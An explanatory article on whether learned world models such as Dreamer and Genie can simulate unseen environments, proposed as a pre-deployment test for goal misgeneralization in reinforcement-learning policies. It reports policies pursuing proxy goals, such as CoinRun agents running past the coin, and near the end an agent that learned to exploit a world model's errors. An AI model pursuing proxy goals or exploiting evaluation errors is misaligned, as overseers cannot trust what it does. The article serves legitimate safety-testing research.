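# Can learned world models simulate environments absent from their training data?

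## World models, policies and the test for misgeneralization

A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent would observe after each action it might take. Developers build world models mostly to reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs, so that a game-playing program or a robot can practice on predictions instead of in the game or the laboratory. An agent that behaves well in every situation in its training can still pursue the wrong goal in a new one. Developers might be able to test for this by using a world model to simulate the new situation before the agent encounters it. For that to work, the model has to predict an environment that may also be missing from its own training data.

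The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward. An agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated parking lot or a real kitchen. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image, and takes an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number that scores what happened. The policy is the learned rule the agent uses to choose actions from its observations, and training adjusts it to increase total future reward. An episode is one run from start to finish. A configuration is everything that defines one instance of an environment (its layout, its objects and their positions, and its rules), so each level of a platform game is a configuration.

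A policy can interact with a world model instead of the environment. The policy picks an action, the model predicts what follows, and the policy picks its next action based on that prediction. This sequence of predicted steps is called an imagined rollout. Because each prediction builds on the one before, a small early error can grow.

### Dreamer: predicting internal states

Much of the work on training policies in imagined rollouts belongs to the Dreamer family of algorithms. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3. A single time step *t* of a game is enough to show how it works.

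A recurrent network first updates a running summary of the past, the recurrent state $h_t$. Its inputs are the previous summary, a compact code for the previous image, and the previous action:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

When the new image $x_t$ arrives, an encoder combines it with the summary and produces a probability distribution over the new code $z_t$. This distribution, $q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$, is the posterior. A second network, the prior $p(z_t \mid h_t)$, predicts the same code from the summary alone.

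Training narrows the gap between the two distributions, mostly by teaching the prior to predict the encoder's output. A tenth of the weight goes to training the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. The encoder could make its codes perfectly predictable by putting no information in them. To prevent this, DreamerV3 stops penalizing the gap once it falls below a small threshold and requires the model to reconstruct its inputs from the codes.

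Several small output networks, or heads, take the pair $(h_t, z_t)$ as input. The image head reconstructs the observation, the reward head predicts the reward, and the termination head predicts whether the episode continues.

An imagined rollout uses the same components without incoming images, starting from the codes of a recorded moment. At each step, the policy picks an action based on the internal state, the recurrent network updates the summary, and the prior supplies the next code without correction from the posterior. DreamerV3 trains its policy on stretches of about 16 such steps, while another network, the critic, estimates the reward after those steps. Predictions can run longer than this. Given 5 context images and a list of actions, Hafner and colleagues' model predicted the next 45 frames of a maze, and did the same for a four-legged robot.

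Two details matter for testing. First, the policy learns from internal states rather than predicted pictures, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) also notes of DreamerV3. Second, every rollout begins from recorded experience, so the standard design has no obvious way to start one in a level that nobody has played.

### Genie and Dreamer 4: predicting pictures

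Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained Google DeepMind's Genie on 30,000 hours of internet videos of two-dimensional platform games, with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. The system has three parts. A tokenizer turns each frame into discrete codes and back. A latent action model compares successive frames and assigns the change between them to one of eight learned actions. A dynamics model predicts the next frame's codes from the past codes and an action, and the tokenizer's decoder turns them into an image. To play, a user supplies a starting image and then picks one of the eight actions at each frame.

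This design doesn't predict reward, so someone has to judge from the generated images whether a policy reached its goal. A policy trained with its own set of actions also needs those actions translated into Genie's eight codes. Bruce and colleagues compare learning what each code does to learning the buttons on a new controller.

The successor, *Genie 2*, takes keyboard and mouse input, which removes the translation problem. Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) used it to generate a forest scene with a red door and a blue door from one prompt image. They then ran SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in 3D games, inside the scene and told it to open one door or the other. This let them observe a policy in an environment it never trained on. But the forest has no real counterpart, so the demonstration cannot show whether SIMA would have done the same in an actual game with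 the same two doors.

Dreamer 4 combines the two lines of work. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a tokenizer and a dynamics model on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, paired with the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The dynamics model starts each new frame as noise and denoises it in four passes, given the earlier frames' codes and the actions. They then added a reward head and a policy head and improved the policy using only imagined rollouts. Human players completed 14 of 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. The larger model is slower to sample from than earlier Dreamers, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Hansen and Wang (2026), in *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints*, released a smaller open model with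 the same design, which has a 250-million-parameter dynamics model and was trained on 427 hours of data from 210 control tasks.

All these systems predict compact codes from one step to the next, but they differ in whether they output images. The Genie models and Dreamer 4 have decoders that turn every predicted step into a frame. DreamerV3 also has an image head, but uses it to shape the codes during training and can ignore it during a rollout. *MuDreamer* (2024) drops image reconstruction, so viewing its internal states requires building a separate decoder. This matters to testers because a policy that learned from screen images needs a world model that produces them, while a policy that learned from one model's internal states can run only where those states are available.

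### The coin at the end of the level

Such a test would look for goal misgeneralization, in which a policy stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The standard example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle or an enemy kills the character. The only reward comes from collecting the coin, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The game generates each level from a seed, so it can produce many new levels.

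Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for 200 million steps on 100,000 of these levels, with the coin always in its usual place. They then tested it on levels where the coin was at a random but reachable spot. The policy still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the right-hand end.

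Throughout training, "get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned exactly the same reward, so no training level distinguished the intended goal from the proxy goal of reaching the end. According to Koch and colleagues, this sort of failure requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, a proxy that roughly tracks the reward during training, and a test environment in which the two diverge. These conditions are easy to meet, but they do not guarantee a failure. Which goal a policy learns then depends on what is easiest for the learning algorithm to learn, and "keep moving right" is a very easy rule.

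Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) replicated the *CoinRun* experiment, training a policy in the same way and running it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The policy collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them, compared with 55.50 percent for a script that only ever moved or jumped to the right. (Their baseline differs from the original experiment's, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.) A policy that the same team retrained toward the coin, after a human had picked the correct goal out of two candidates, reached 71.70 percent. Only about 16 percentage points separate the script from the retrained policy, so a score alone is a poor guide to the goal. The paths are much more informative. In one episode, the standard policy repeatedly jumps against the right-hand wall, with the coin in plain view behind it.

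Small changes to the training levels can make a policy less likely to pursue the wrong goal. Koch and colleagues trained further policies with the coin placed at random in 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of levels. The more often the coin moved, the less often the trained policy ran past it to the end of the level. Most of the improvement came with the first 2 percent, roughly 2,000 levels in 100,000, which cut these failures to about a third. Moving the coin within a smaller area can also work. The companion website to *Goal Misgeneralization*, a study discussed below, shows policies that trained with the coin anywhere in the right-hand fifth of the level and afterwards went for it wherever it was, although the site's main clips are hand-picked.

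Varied training does not always prevent goal misgeneralization, however. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still found it in grid worlds under domain randomization, the usual practice of training on randomly generated configurations. Methods that train more on levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable result were more robust, though not perfectly.

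"Reach the end" is a loose description of what the CoinRun policy had learned. In a later version of their work, Koch and colleagues replaced the solid wall at the end of the level with one that the character could walk through. The critic, the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. Yet in all 114 cases in which the policy reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. So a researcher can be right that a policy learned the wrong goal but misidentify which goal it learned, as this additional unusual configuration revealed.

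Policies have also misgeneralized after other kinds of change between training and test. Koch and colleagues trained a policy in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it still went to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another policy, trained to fetch a yellow gem, almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) changed the episode length. Their policy learned to gather apples and pick up shields against monsters in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are nearly always around. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. A simulation would have to stay accurate well past step 25 to show this failure.

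### Wrong goal or lost skill

A policy can also fail in a new situation because it can no longer act competently. Langosco, Koch and colleagues also illustrate this with CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When they altered the contrast of the screen image, the policy could no longer play. Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single 3D environment, where an agent has to visit colored spheres in the right order and has learned to do so by following an expert. When its view was flipped upside down, the agent got stuck near the edge of the map. When its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the partner skillfully and collected one penalty after another. The stuck agent scored about zero and the skillful one scored far lower, which is why safety researchers care about the difference between the two failures.

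Armstrong and colleagues write the definition down formally. Let $R$ be the intended reward and $R'$ the proxy, let $E$ be the training environments and $E'$ the test environments, and let $\pi^R$ stand for a policy that maximizes $R$. A policy $\pi$ misgeneralizes its goal if

$$\text{on } E:\ \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \qquad\qquad \text{on } E':\ \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R}$$

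Shah and colleagues add the condition that the policy must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task there after a little further training. Otherwise, they count the failure as one of competence. Neither group requires the network to represent a goal explicitly. Both use "the policy pursues the end of the level" to mean that this description fits the policy's behavior and helps to predict it.

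How well a goal explains an agent's behavior can be measured in simple cases. Koch and colleagues compared two explanations for each path across a 20-by-20 grid: the agent was heading for a particular square, or it was a device that maps what lies directly in front of it to an action. Their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's former location were goal-directed, and 0.0674 for paths that imitated a loss of skill. The method needs a list of possible goals in advance and quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice people judge by watching the agent.

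### Moving the coin inside a world model

The proposal is to test the trained policy before deployment by building the moved-coin level inside a world model, running the policy there and watching where it goes. If it turns aside to get the coin, it has learned the intended goal, at least for this kind of change. If it clears every obstacle and runs on to the wall, it has learned the proxy goal. If it falls into the lava, its skills have failed and the test does not show which goal it learned.

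Nobody needs the proposal for CoinRun itself, since a programmer can edit the game. But CoinRun is a useful check because the edited game gives the true answer for comparison. The proposal would be useful where no editable simulator exists or where real trials are slow or dangerous. For example, running a partly trained policy on a physical robot is often unsafe, which is one reason Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap give for training offline.

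The closest published work is *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a tool for finding failures. It adapts a Dreamer-style model so that a rollout can start from a configuration that nobody has run. In the parking task, the configuration is a list of 24 numbers that gives the target slot, the car's starting position and which other slots are full. One network turns the list into the first recurrent state. The model also receives an encoded copy of the list at every later step, so that the layout stays available as the car moves. The prior then predicts the episode several times with different random draws, and the tool averages the predicted failures into one score. The real simulator then checks the configurations with high scores.

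DreamTest differs from the proposal in two ways. First, it never runs the policy. An extra head, trained on logs of the agent's behavior, predicts what the agent would do, so the prediction depends on how accurately the head imitates the agent in new configurations. Second, its score does not separate goals from skills. A parking episode fails if the car hits something or does not park, so a car that drove expertly to the wrong slot would count the same as one that crashed. A test for goal misgeneralization has to run the policy itself and record its path.

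It also needs some way to tell the world model which configuration to simulate. There are four main ones.

- An edited first frame. The tester takes a screenshot, paints the coin somewhere else and starts the rollout from the result. This suits Genie and Dreamer 4, but the frame fixes only what is visible in it, and the model has to invent the rest of the level. Unfamiliar frames can also defeat a model: an early version of Dreamer 4 with no training video of the Nether, Minecraft's lava-filled underworld, did poorly when Hafner and colleagues started it there.

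- A text prompt. For Genie 2, a separate image generator turns the description into the first frame. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* accepts text directly and allows further edits while the simulation runs. Words are convenient for "a coin on the middle platform" and hopeless for exact geometry.

- A configuration vector, as in DreamTest. It is precise, and it covers parts of the level that no single frame shows. Its weakness is that a model learns what a number means only if the number varies in the training data. If the coin's position was the same in every training level, a new value for it is an input with no learned meaning.

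- A context variable, meaning an input or inferred quantity that tells the model which rules or physical parameters are in force, such as the strength of gravity. The tester can set it directly, or the model can estimate it from the last few steps. It is the natural choice for changed rules, and of little help in moving a coin.

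## What counts as absent from the training data

All four methods let a tester set up a level that the world model never trained on. How far a tester can trust the resulting rollout depends on how that level differs from the training data. A model that predicts newly generated CoinRun levels well may predict poorly once the jump button stops working, even though both situations are new to it.

### Four kinds of novelty

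We can write a configuration as a list of factors, $c = (c_1, \dots, c_K)$, such as the coin's position, the height of each platform and the number of enemies. The joint support $S$ of the training data is the set of configurations that the data-generating process could have produced. Each factor's own support $S_k$ is the set of values that factor can take in that process. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026), a benchmark for world models, compares $S$ with the product $S_1 \times \dots \times S_K$, which contains every combination of those values. The product is usually far larger than $S$, and the paper calls the part outside $S$ the combinatorial gap.

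A new draw from the same generator, such as a CoinRun level from an unused seed, is a configuration inside $S$ that happens to be missing from the records.

A new combination lies in the combinatorial gap: each $c_k$ is in $S_k$, but $c$ is outside $S$. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, trained image models on pictures of two balls, with never more than one ball in the upper half. A picture with both balls high is a new combination. The parts can also be whole objects, as *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) points out, for example three stacked blocks after training on two. (The number of blocks is then also a new value, so the categories can overlap.)

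A new value means that at least one $c_k$ lies outside $S_k$. Usually the value lies beyond the training range, which calls for extrapolation. For example, the shield-collecting policy described earlier trained in episodes of 25 steps, so an episode length of 200 was a new value. A value can also fall in a gap inside the range, which calls for interpolation. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a single test can require both if one factor stays within its training range while another leaves it.

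A changed rule alters what an action does. If $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, then a rule has changed when $T_{\text{test}}(s' \mid s, a) \neq T_{\text{train}}(s' \mid s, a)$ for some state and action that the training data covers. The CoinRun wall that became passable is an example. *PhyWorldBench*, a benchmark for video generators, includes a category of "Anti-Physics" prompts that violate real physics. If a rule depends on a context variable that already varied during training, such as gravity, a new setting of that variable counts only as a new draw or a new value.

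Whether the moved coin counts as a new value or a new combination depends on how someone divides the environment into factors. The coin's coordinate had only one value in training, so a coin in the middle of the level has a new value. But coins and middle platforms both appeared in training, so a coin on a middle platform is also a new combination. Nam and colleagues count only factors that vary in training (a block that is always gray has no color factor), so under their rule the coin's position isn't a factor at all. The distinction matters because the strongest theoretical guarantees cover new combinations but not new values.

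### Thin coverage and no coverage

Coverage varies by degree even within the support of the training data. A situation that occurs once in a million recorded steps is inside the support, but a model may still predict it badly. A finite dataset also makes it hard to tell a rare situation from an impossible one. In practice, "absent" therefore often means below a chosen density threshold. Nam and colleagues, for example, estimate the density of the training data and set a threshold that only the sparsest 1 percent of training points fall below. They then count how much of the test data lies above it.

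The remedy depends on whether an environment is rare in the training data or absent from it. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026), Hansen and Wang closed a substantial part of the gap caused by hallucinations (plausible but wrong predictions) just by sampling their existing data evenly across tasks. This works only for environments that already appear in the data. For entirely new environments, they had to collect new trajectories, though as few as 50 were enough to adapt a 350-million-parameter model.

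Coverage also has to include actions. A level can be perfectly familiar while the policy does things in it that nobody recorded. Suppose that a policy $\pi$ collected the data. On average, the records then show

$$T^{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s, a)\, \pi(a \mid s)\, da,$$

which is what usually happens after state $s$, given how $\pi$ usually acts there. If $\pi$ nearly always takes the same action in $s$, a world model can fit the records by learning $T^{\pi}$ and ignoring the action it receives.

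Nam and colleagues found signs of this in a task where an agent pushes a block to a target. The experts who supplied the data moved toward the block whenever they were far from it. When the researchers fed other actions into a model trained on this data, its predictions changed less in regions where the experts' behavior was most uniform. They then used such models to plan for an agent that had to avoid the block. One model's success rate fell from 84.7 percent on the original task to 27.3 percent on the new one. A similar model, which also learned to infer the action from the change it caused, stayed at about 85 percent.

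This kind of error is a problem for goal tests. If everyone in the world model's training data went for the coin, a model that ignores actions could show the tested policy collecting the coin whatever buttons it pressed.

### Whose training data

The policy and the world model can learn from different data, so "out-of-distribution" means little without a named dataset. Naming the dataset may be impossible for large video models. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) tested video generators on real accidents, such as falls and kitchen mishaps. The developers had not disclosed their training videos, so the researchers use "out-of-distribution" to mean a departure from everyday routine, without claiming that the models had never trained on a similar clip.

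Where both datasets are known, there are four cases.

| | Familiar to the world model | New to the world model |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the policy** | The intended goal and the proxy goal lead to the same behavior, so the test cannot reveal a wrong goal. It can check the model against the policy's known behavior. | Odd behavior points to an error in the world model, because the policy's real behavior here is known. |
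| **New to the policy** | The test can reveal a proxy goal, as long as the model is accurate on configurations of this kind. | The outcome depends on how the model fills the gap in its data. It can suggest a failure to look for in reality, but cannot confirm one or rule it out. |

A tester wants the lower left cell, where the environment is absent from the policy's training data but present in the world model's. This requires a world model with broader experience than the policy, for example one trained on other people's recordings with the coin in many places. A standard Dreamer agent is of little use here because its world model learns from the agent's own experience. If the coin was always in the same place in that experience, the world model has no training data with the coin anywhere else.

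### The corridor

A small example shows why the lower right cell is difficult. An agent starts in cell 1 of a ten-cell corridor and moves one cell left or right at each step. A coin is always in cell 10. The records contain many moves in both directions, so they cover the effects of both well. Every episode ends when the agent arrives in cell 10, touches the coin and receives a reward of 1.

Let $x$ be the agent's cell and $c$ the coin's cell. Two reward rules fit every record:

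$$r_{\text{coin}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x = c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{end}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x = 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Two rules for ending the episode fit equally well: it ends when the agent touches the coin, or when the agent reaches cell 10. That makes four possible world models, all without a single error on the training data. Now put the coin in cell 4 and run a policy that always moves right. (Assume that the coin disappears once the agent has touched it.)

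| Reward for | Episode ends on | Predicted rollout |
|---|---|---|
| touching the coin | touching the coin | Reward in cell 4, where the episode ends |
| touching the coin | reaching cell 10 | Reward in cell 4, then on to cell 10 |
| reaching cell 10 | touching the coin | No reward, and the episode ends in cell 4 |
| reaching cell 10 | reaching cell 10 | No reward in cell 4, then a reward in cell 10 |

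The ending rule matters more than the reward rule. A tester who watches the path can ignore the predicted reward, but if the episode ends when the agent touches the coin, a policy that seeks the coin and one that just runs right produce the same rollout, so the test can't distinguish them. Starting the agent in cell 7 would help, because the coin-seeking policy would then turn left at the first step and the other would not. Careful design can make a test depend less on the rules that the data leaves open, but the test still assumes that the agent moves normally when the coin is somewhere new, which the data doesn't confirm either.

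More episodes with the coin in cell 10 would not help, because all four models fit them equally well, so training error can never separate the models. Nam and colleagues make the general point that world models can agree everywhere on the training support and still disagree on new combinations.

This data therefore can't determine which model the network learns, but other data could help. One recorded walk down the corridor with the coin in cell 4 would settle both rules for that position, and videos of other games, where touching a coin makes it vanish and raises the score, would at least favor one of them. Without such data, the result depends on the assumptions built into the network and its training method, intentionally or not.

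Video models have such built-in preferences. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested whether video generators learn physical laws from footage. They found that in new cases the models imitated the closest training example, where closeness depended most on color, then size, then velocity, and least on shape. The policy that chose a yellow star over a red gem also put color before shape, so a world model and a policy might well make the same mistake in cases missing from their training data.

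Peddi and colleagues gave four video generators the footage up to the moment when an accident became unavoidable. The generators mostly continued with routine activity, and human judges found that only 6.8 to 14.0 percent of the continuations showed the accident that had really happened. The researchers then added a text warning, written by a language model that had seen only the same footage. This raised the match to 62.2 percent for one generator, but only to between 9.3 and 19.4 percent for the other three. The footage therefore contained usable signs of the accident, but the generators mostly defaulted to routine activity despite them.

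### What assumptions buy for new combinations

Some assumptions come with a proof. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, studied pictures of two simple shapes. A program draws each shape separately from its properties (position, size, shape and color) and then overlays the two drawings:

$$f(z_1, z_2) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1),\, \varphi_2(z_2)\big)$$

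Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the properties, $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ draw the shapes, and the composition function $C$ merges the drawings. Suppose that a learned model matches $f$ perfectly on the training data. The theorem guarantees that it also matches $f$ on every new combination, under three main conditions. The model must use the same $C$ as the true process. Every value of each shape's properties must appear somewhere in training. And the training combinations must vary enough to reveal each component fully, so that if one shape can hide another, every pixel of the hidden shape has to be visible in some picture. (There are also technical conditions on smoothness and on one known starting point.)

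Experiments by Wiedemer and colleagues show how much the built-in structure contributes. In the training pictures, one shape kept a fixed basic form while the other varied. An ordinary network reproduced pictures of this kind well, with an $R^2$ of 0.948 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average), but its score fell to −0.500 over all combinations. A network with the overlay step built in scored 0.957 on pictures like those in training and 0.951 over all combinations. When they removed a range of horizontal positions from the training data, this network failed in exactly that range.

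Video models don't verifiably meet any of the theorem's main conditions. They don't receive the true properties of each object, which the theorem assumes as training inputs, or the correct $C$, which for a real scene would have to cover shadows and reflections as well as overlap. They also don't fit their training data perfectly. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so a video model may still generalize without the theorem's guarantee. One of Wiedemer and colleagues' variants broke the variation condition and still generalized, with an even lower error.

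Lachapelle and colleagues remove the need for true properties. Their model learns from images alone, but it has to build each image as a sum of separate parts:

$$f(z) = \sum_{B} f^{(B)}(z_B)$$

Each block $z_B$ describes one object. If the true process is also such a sum, the learned model recovers the objects and draws every new combination of them correctly. The proof further requires that

- the model reconstructs its training images exactly;
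- the true drawing functions are sufficiently nonlinear;
- different values of a block always produce different drawings;
- the training values form one connected region with no isolated points or thin threads.

In the experiment with the two balls, the additive model could draw both balls high, and a non-additive model could not.

A sum cannot represent one object passing in front of another, which happens in almost any video. On/off factors, such as whether a door is open, also violate the theorem's condition on the training region. A new combination of familiar values may be impossible in the real environment, such as two solid balls in the same place, but the theorem still guarantees that the model will draw it faithfully.

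A milder assumption, locality, can also help in the kind of network that many video generators use. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) tested whether image generators could produce scenes with more objects than they had trained on. Some could, and in those models each part of the image depended only on nearby pixels and the relevant part of the request. When Bradley enforced this locality in a model that had failed, it succeeded.

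How a tester describes the configuration also matters. According to *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models* (2025), models recombine familiar parts less well if their training descriptions were coarse or incomplete. Text captions usually have both faults. The paper suggests a link to Wiedemer and colleagues' conditions but doesn't claim to prove it.

Neither theorem applies to the corridor, because both need every value to appear in training and the coin has only ever been in cell 10, so cell 4 is a new value. Additivity helps to draw the scene, but it would lead to the wrong reward rule if the reward depends on touching the coin. Touching the coin depends on whether two positions match, and no sum of the form $g(x) + h(c)$ can express that. A reward head with this form would fit all the records but, apart from a constant, could only learn the reward for reaching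 cell 10.

Both theorems are also about pictures, while a world model has to predict what happens next. Nam and colleagues offer a counterpart for dynamics. They split the environment's rules into small mechanisms that each depend on only a few inputs, with one mechanism for each factor and each mode of interaction, such as free movement or contact. If the model has learned each mechanism $k$ to within an error $\epsilon_k$, and each mechanism receives only inputs at test time that it also received in training, then the total one-step error is at most $\sqrt{\sum_k \epsilon_k^2}$, however unusual the scene is as a whole.

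In the corridor, this guarantee depends on choosing the right inputs for the reward mechanism. If the input is the distance between the agent and the coin, a coin in cell 4 adds nothing new, because the records contain every distance from nine cells down to zero. If the input is the agent's cell, the coin again adds nothing new, because the records contain all ten cells. Both versions satisfy the coverage condition, but they make opposite predictions for a coin in cell 4. Nam and colleagues state that their result is conditional and that expert recordings may not be enough to identify the mechanisms.

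Their experiments suggest that contact between objects causes the difficulty. They gave some models the true positions of everything, which ruled out errors in reading the image. Planning with these models still worked on new tasks that involved only free movement. But one of the models succeeded 74 percent of the time at inserting a peg, which it had trained on, and only 17 percent of the time at pulling one out.

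### What robustness requires

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes with changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, which describes how each variable responds to the variables that directly cause it. This model predicts what would happen if someone set a variable by hand, as well as which values tend to occur together.

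The changes they consider are local interventions, which replace a variable's value $v$ with $f(v)$ regardless of the other variables. Moving an object is one of their examples. Let $\sigma$ be a known mixture of such changes, $U$ the agent's utility, $\pi_\sigma$ the policy it adopts under $\sigma$ and $\pi^*_\sigma$ the best possible policy. Suppose that for every $\sigma$

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta.$$

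Then, for almost all environments, an observer could reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's policies alone. In the proof, the observer gradually changes the mixture, finds the points where the best decision switches, and calculates the model's probabilities from them. The reconstruction error is zero at $\delta = 0$ and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find good policies under all these changes.

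So if the training data cannot identify the causal model, no training method can guarantee this robustness from that data alone. In the corridor, for example, moving the coin is a local intervention, but the records fit "the coin causes the reward" and "cell 10 causes the reward" equally well.

The theorem assumes an agent with low regret under interventions on every variable in the environment, so it doesn't show that an impressive video model must contain a causal model. A video generator has no utility and makes no decisions, and nobody has tested one against anything close to that range of changes. The proof also covers only decisions that leave the environment unchanged, such as classifying an image, which excludes games and robots. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to lift that restriction. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up on this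 restriction, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

The same 2026 paper treats each change to the environment as an intervention on a known causal model. With such a model, a tester can evaluate a policy under any change they specify, which is what the moved-coin test needs. But the causal model is hard to get. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) argues that DreamerV3 and similar systems learn only which things occur together, and so tend to confuse how the environment works with coincidences in the data. That criticism seems too harsh for actions, since an agent that explores does intervene when it presses a button, but it is fair for the coin, which nobody ever moved.

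## What counts as a faithful simulation

Suppose that a tester has built the moved-coin level inside a world model and run the policy there. How much the result is worth depends on how faithful the rollout is, and "faithful" can mean at least five things:

- The scene looks right. Each frame resembles what the real screen or camera would show.
- The scene stays put. A platform that leaves the frame is still there when the character turns back.
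- The scene responds to actions. Pressing "left" moves the character left.
- The scene follows the true dynamics. Actions have the same consequences as in the real environment, so a solid wall stops the character.
- The policy behaves as it would in the real environment. It goes to the same places and fails in the same ways.

A test for goal misgeneralization ultimately depends on the policy's behavior. Let $\tau$ be the path that policy $\pi$ takes in configuration $c$, and let $g(\tau)$ sort paths into the outcomes that matter to the tester, such as "turned aside for the coin", "ran past it to the wall" and "died on the way". The model is faithful enough for the test if

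$$P_{\text{model}}\big(g(\tau) \mid \pi, c\big) \approx P_{\text{real}}\big(g(\tau) \mid \pi, c\big).$$

This condition concerns one policy in one configuration, so a model can meet it for one policy and fail it for another. A model can also meet it despite many small errors, because slightly different paths often lead to the same outcome. But checking it directly requires real runs in configuration $c$, which the tester hoped to avoid, so developers mostly measure the other four properties.

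### Good scores on one measure, bad on the next

In *WorldRoamBench*, Xu, Sui and colleagues (2026) scored twelve interactive video models on more than 1,000 cases, each with a starting image and a list of key presses. The visual score combines image quality with how steady that quality stays over the rollout. To test memory, they sent the camera out and back, reconstructed the scene in 3D from each half of the video and compared the two reconstructions. To test control, they estimated the camera's path from the video and checked it against the key presses. To test mechanics, they steered into walls or over edges and checked whether the motion changed as it should. The table gives some of the first-person results, out of 100.

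| Model | Looks | Memory | Control | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 66.2 | 72.1 | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Yume 1.5 | 69.1 | 33.1 | 71.8 | 7.4 |
| LingBot-World | 69.3 | 43.9 | 90.8 | 3.8 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 68.7 | 55.8 | 91.3 | 0.0 |

Yume 1.5 produced slightly better-looking video than Genie 3 but had the worst memory of all twelve models. Genie 3 had the best memory, but its camera movements matched the keys pressed exactly only 62 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for LingBot-World. Matrix-Game 3.0 had the highest control score but passed none of the mechanics tests.

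The low mechanics scores come from the first-person view only. HY-World 1.5, which also scored zero there, reached 41.2 in third-person view. Control and mechanics can also conflict, because a model that correctly stops the camera at a wall departs from the path the keys prescribe. Xu, Sui and colleagues therefore ran the control tests in open spaces.

A model can also produce plausible physics without matching the true dynamics of a particular environment. When researchers made the wall at the end of a CoinRun level passable, a model that stopped the character there would have looked more plausible but been wrong. According to Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, current world models learn which visual patterns tend to follow each other, not the laws that produce them. Their survey also found that only 6 of 163 papers on new systems offered a way to query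 object states or physical parameters during a run. A programmer can read the coin's coordinates directly in CoinRun, but in most world models a tester has to find the coin in the picture and assume that it is still the same coin a second later.

A policy may behave wrongly in a world model even if the model predicts the dynamics perfectly. The CoinRun policy described earlier could no longer play after researchers changed the contrast of the image. A world model that predicted every jump correctly but rendered the level in slightly washed-out colors might therefore make a skilled policy look incompetent.

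In practice, a world model's dynamics are only approximately right, and one error at a decisive moment can reverse the outcome. In one case from *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), a robot policy fails to pick up a cup in the simulator, but the world model shows the robot lifting the cup and pouring out its contents. Success rates can hide such errors. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), models that tracked success rates well could still misrepresent which failures occurred and when.

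Errors may also appear only when a policy trained outside the world model takes over. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, five world models produced games that looked consistent while their own agents played. When the researchers substituted a controller trained separately in the real game, objects disappeared, the ball moved incorrectly, and the predictions responded wrongly to the controller's actions.

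A policy trained inside a world model can learn to rely on the model's errors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a learned version of a video game. The agent found movements that made the fireballs vanish as they formed, but these movements did not work in the real game. A policy that was not trained in the world model has not had the chance to search for such errors, though it can still trigger one by accident.

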